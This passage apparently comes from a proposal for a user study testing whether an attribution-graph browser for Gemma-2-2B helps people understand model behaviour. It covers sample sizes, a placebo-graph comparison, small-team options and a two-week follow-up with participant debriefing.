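The full experiment takes about 300 hours of participants' time, if each session includes half an hour of training, 90 minutes of exploring and half an hour of predictions. A small team could run only the comparison between the real graph and the placebo, which needs 20 people and about 100 hours. It would show whether people learn from the content of the graph, but not whether they would learn as much from a table. A team that already has good evidence that people learn from the content, but doubts that the interface helps, should compare the browser with the table instead.

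The software costs little. The *circuit-tracer* library comes with annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs, and its main tutorial runs on free online hardware, according to its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Birardi and Paulo have released the results of 44,596 interventions, which might already answer many of the team's 20 questions. Patel and colleagues' 100 questions about capitals could supply more prompts. In their study, suppressing the features for the intermediate state or country lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the features' activity raised it.

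A team that can find only 12 people could ask 40 questions per session. Under the same assumptions, this gives roughly the same chance of detecting a 10-point gain, provided that the questions are independent and the browser helps everyone about equally, which is a lot to assume with 12 people. With fewer people, the team should treat the study as a pilot to find out how much scores vary and whether anyone notices the placebo.

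### Asking again two weeks later

Someone who has memorized a few labels may do well in the hour after using a browser but remember nothing useful later. A follow-up after two weeks would help distinguish short-term recall from lasting understanding. Participants answer 20 new questions about the same behaviors, without tools or notes, and again state their confidence. The evaluator also asks whether they have used anything they learned or had any new ideas since.

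People who used the placebo can't provide a fair comparison at the two-week follow-up, because the debriefing has told them that their graph was fake and shown them the real one. Postponing the debriefing would fix this but leave researchers with false beliefs for two weeks, so it is better to limit the follow-up to people who used the table or their usual tools in the other session. There will be at most 40 of them, fewer if some don't reply, and the evaluator should check whether those who drop out had scored worse initially.
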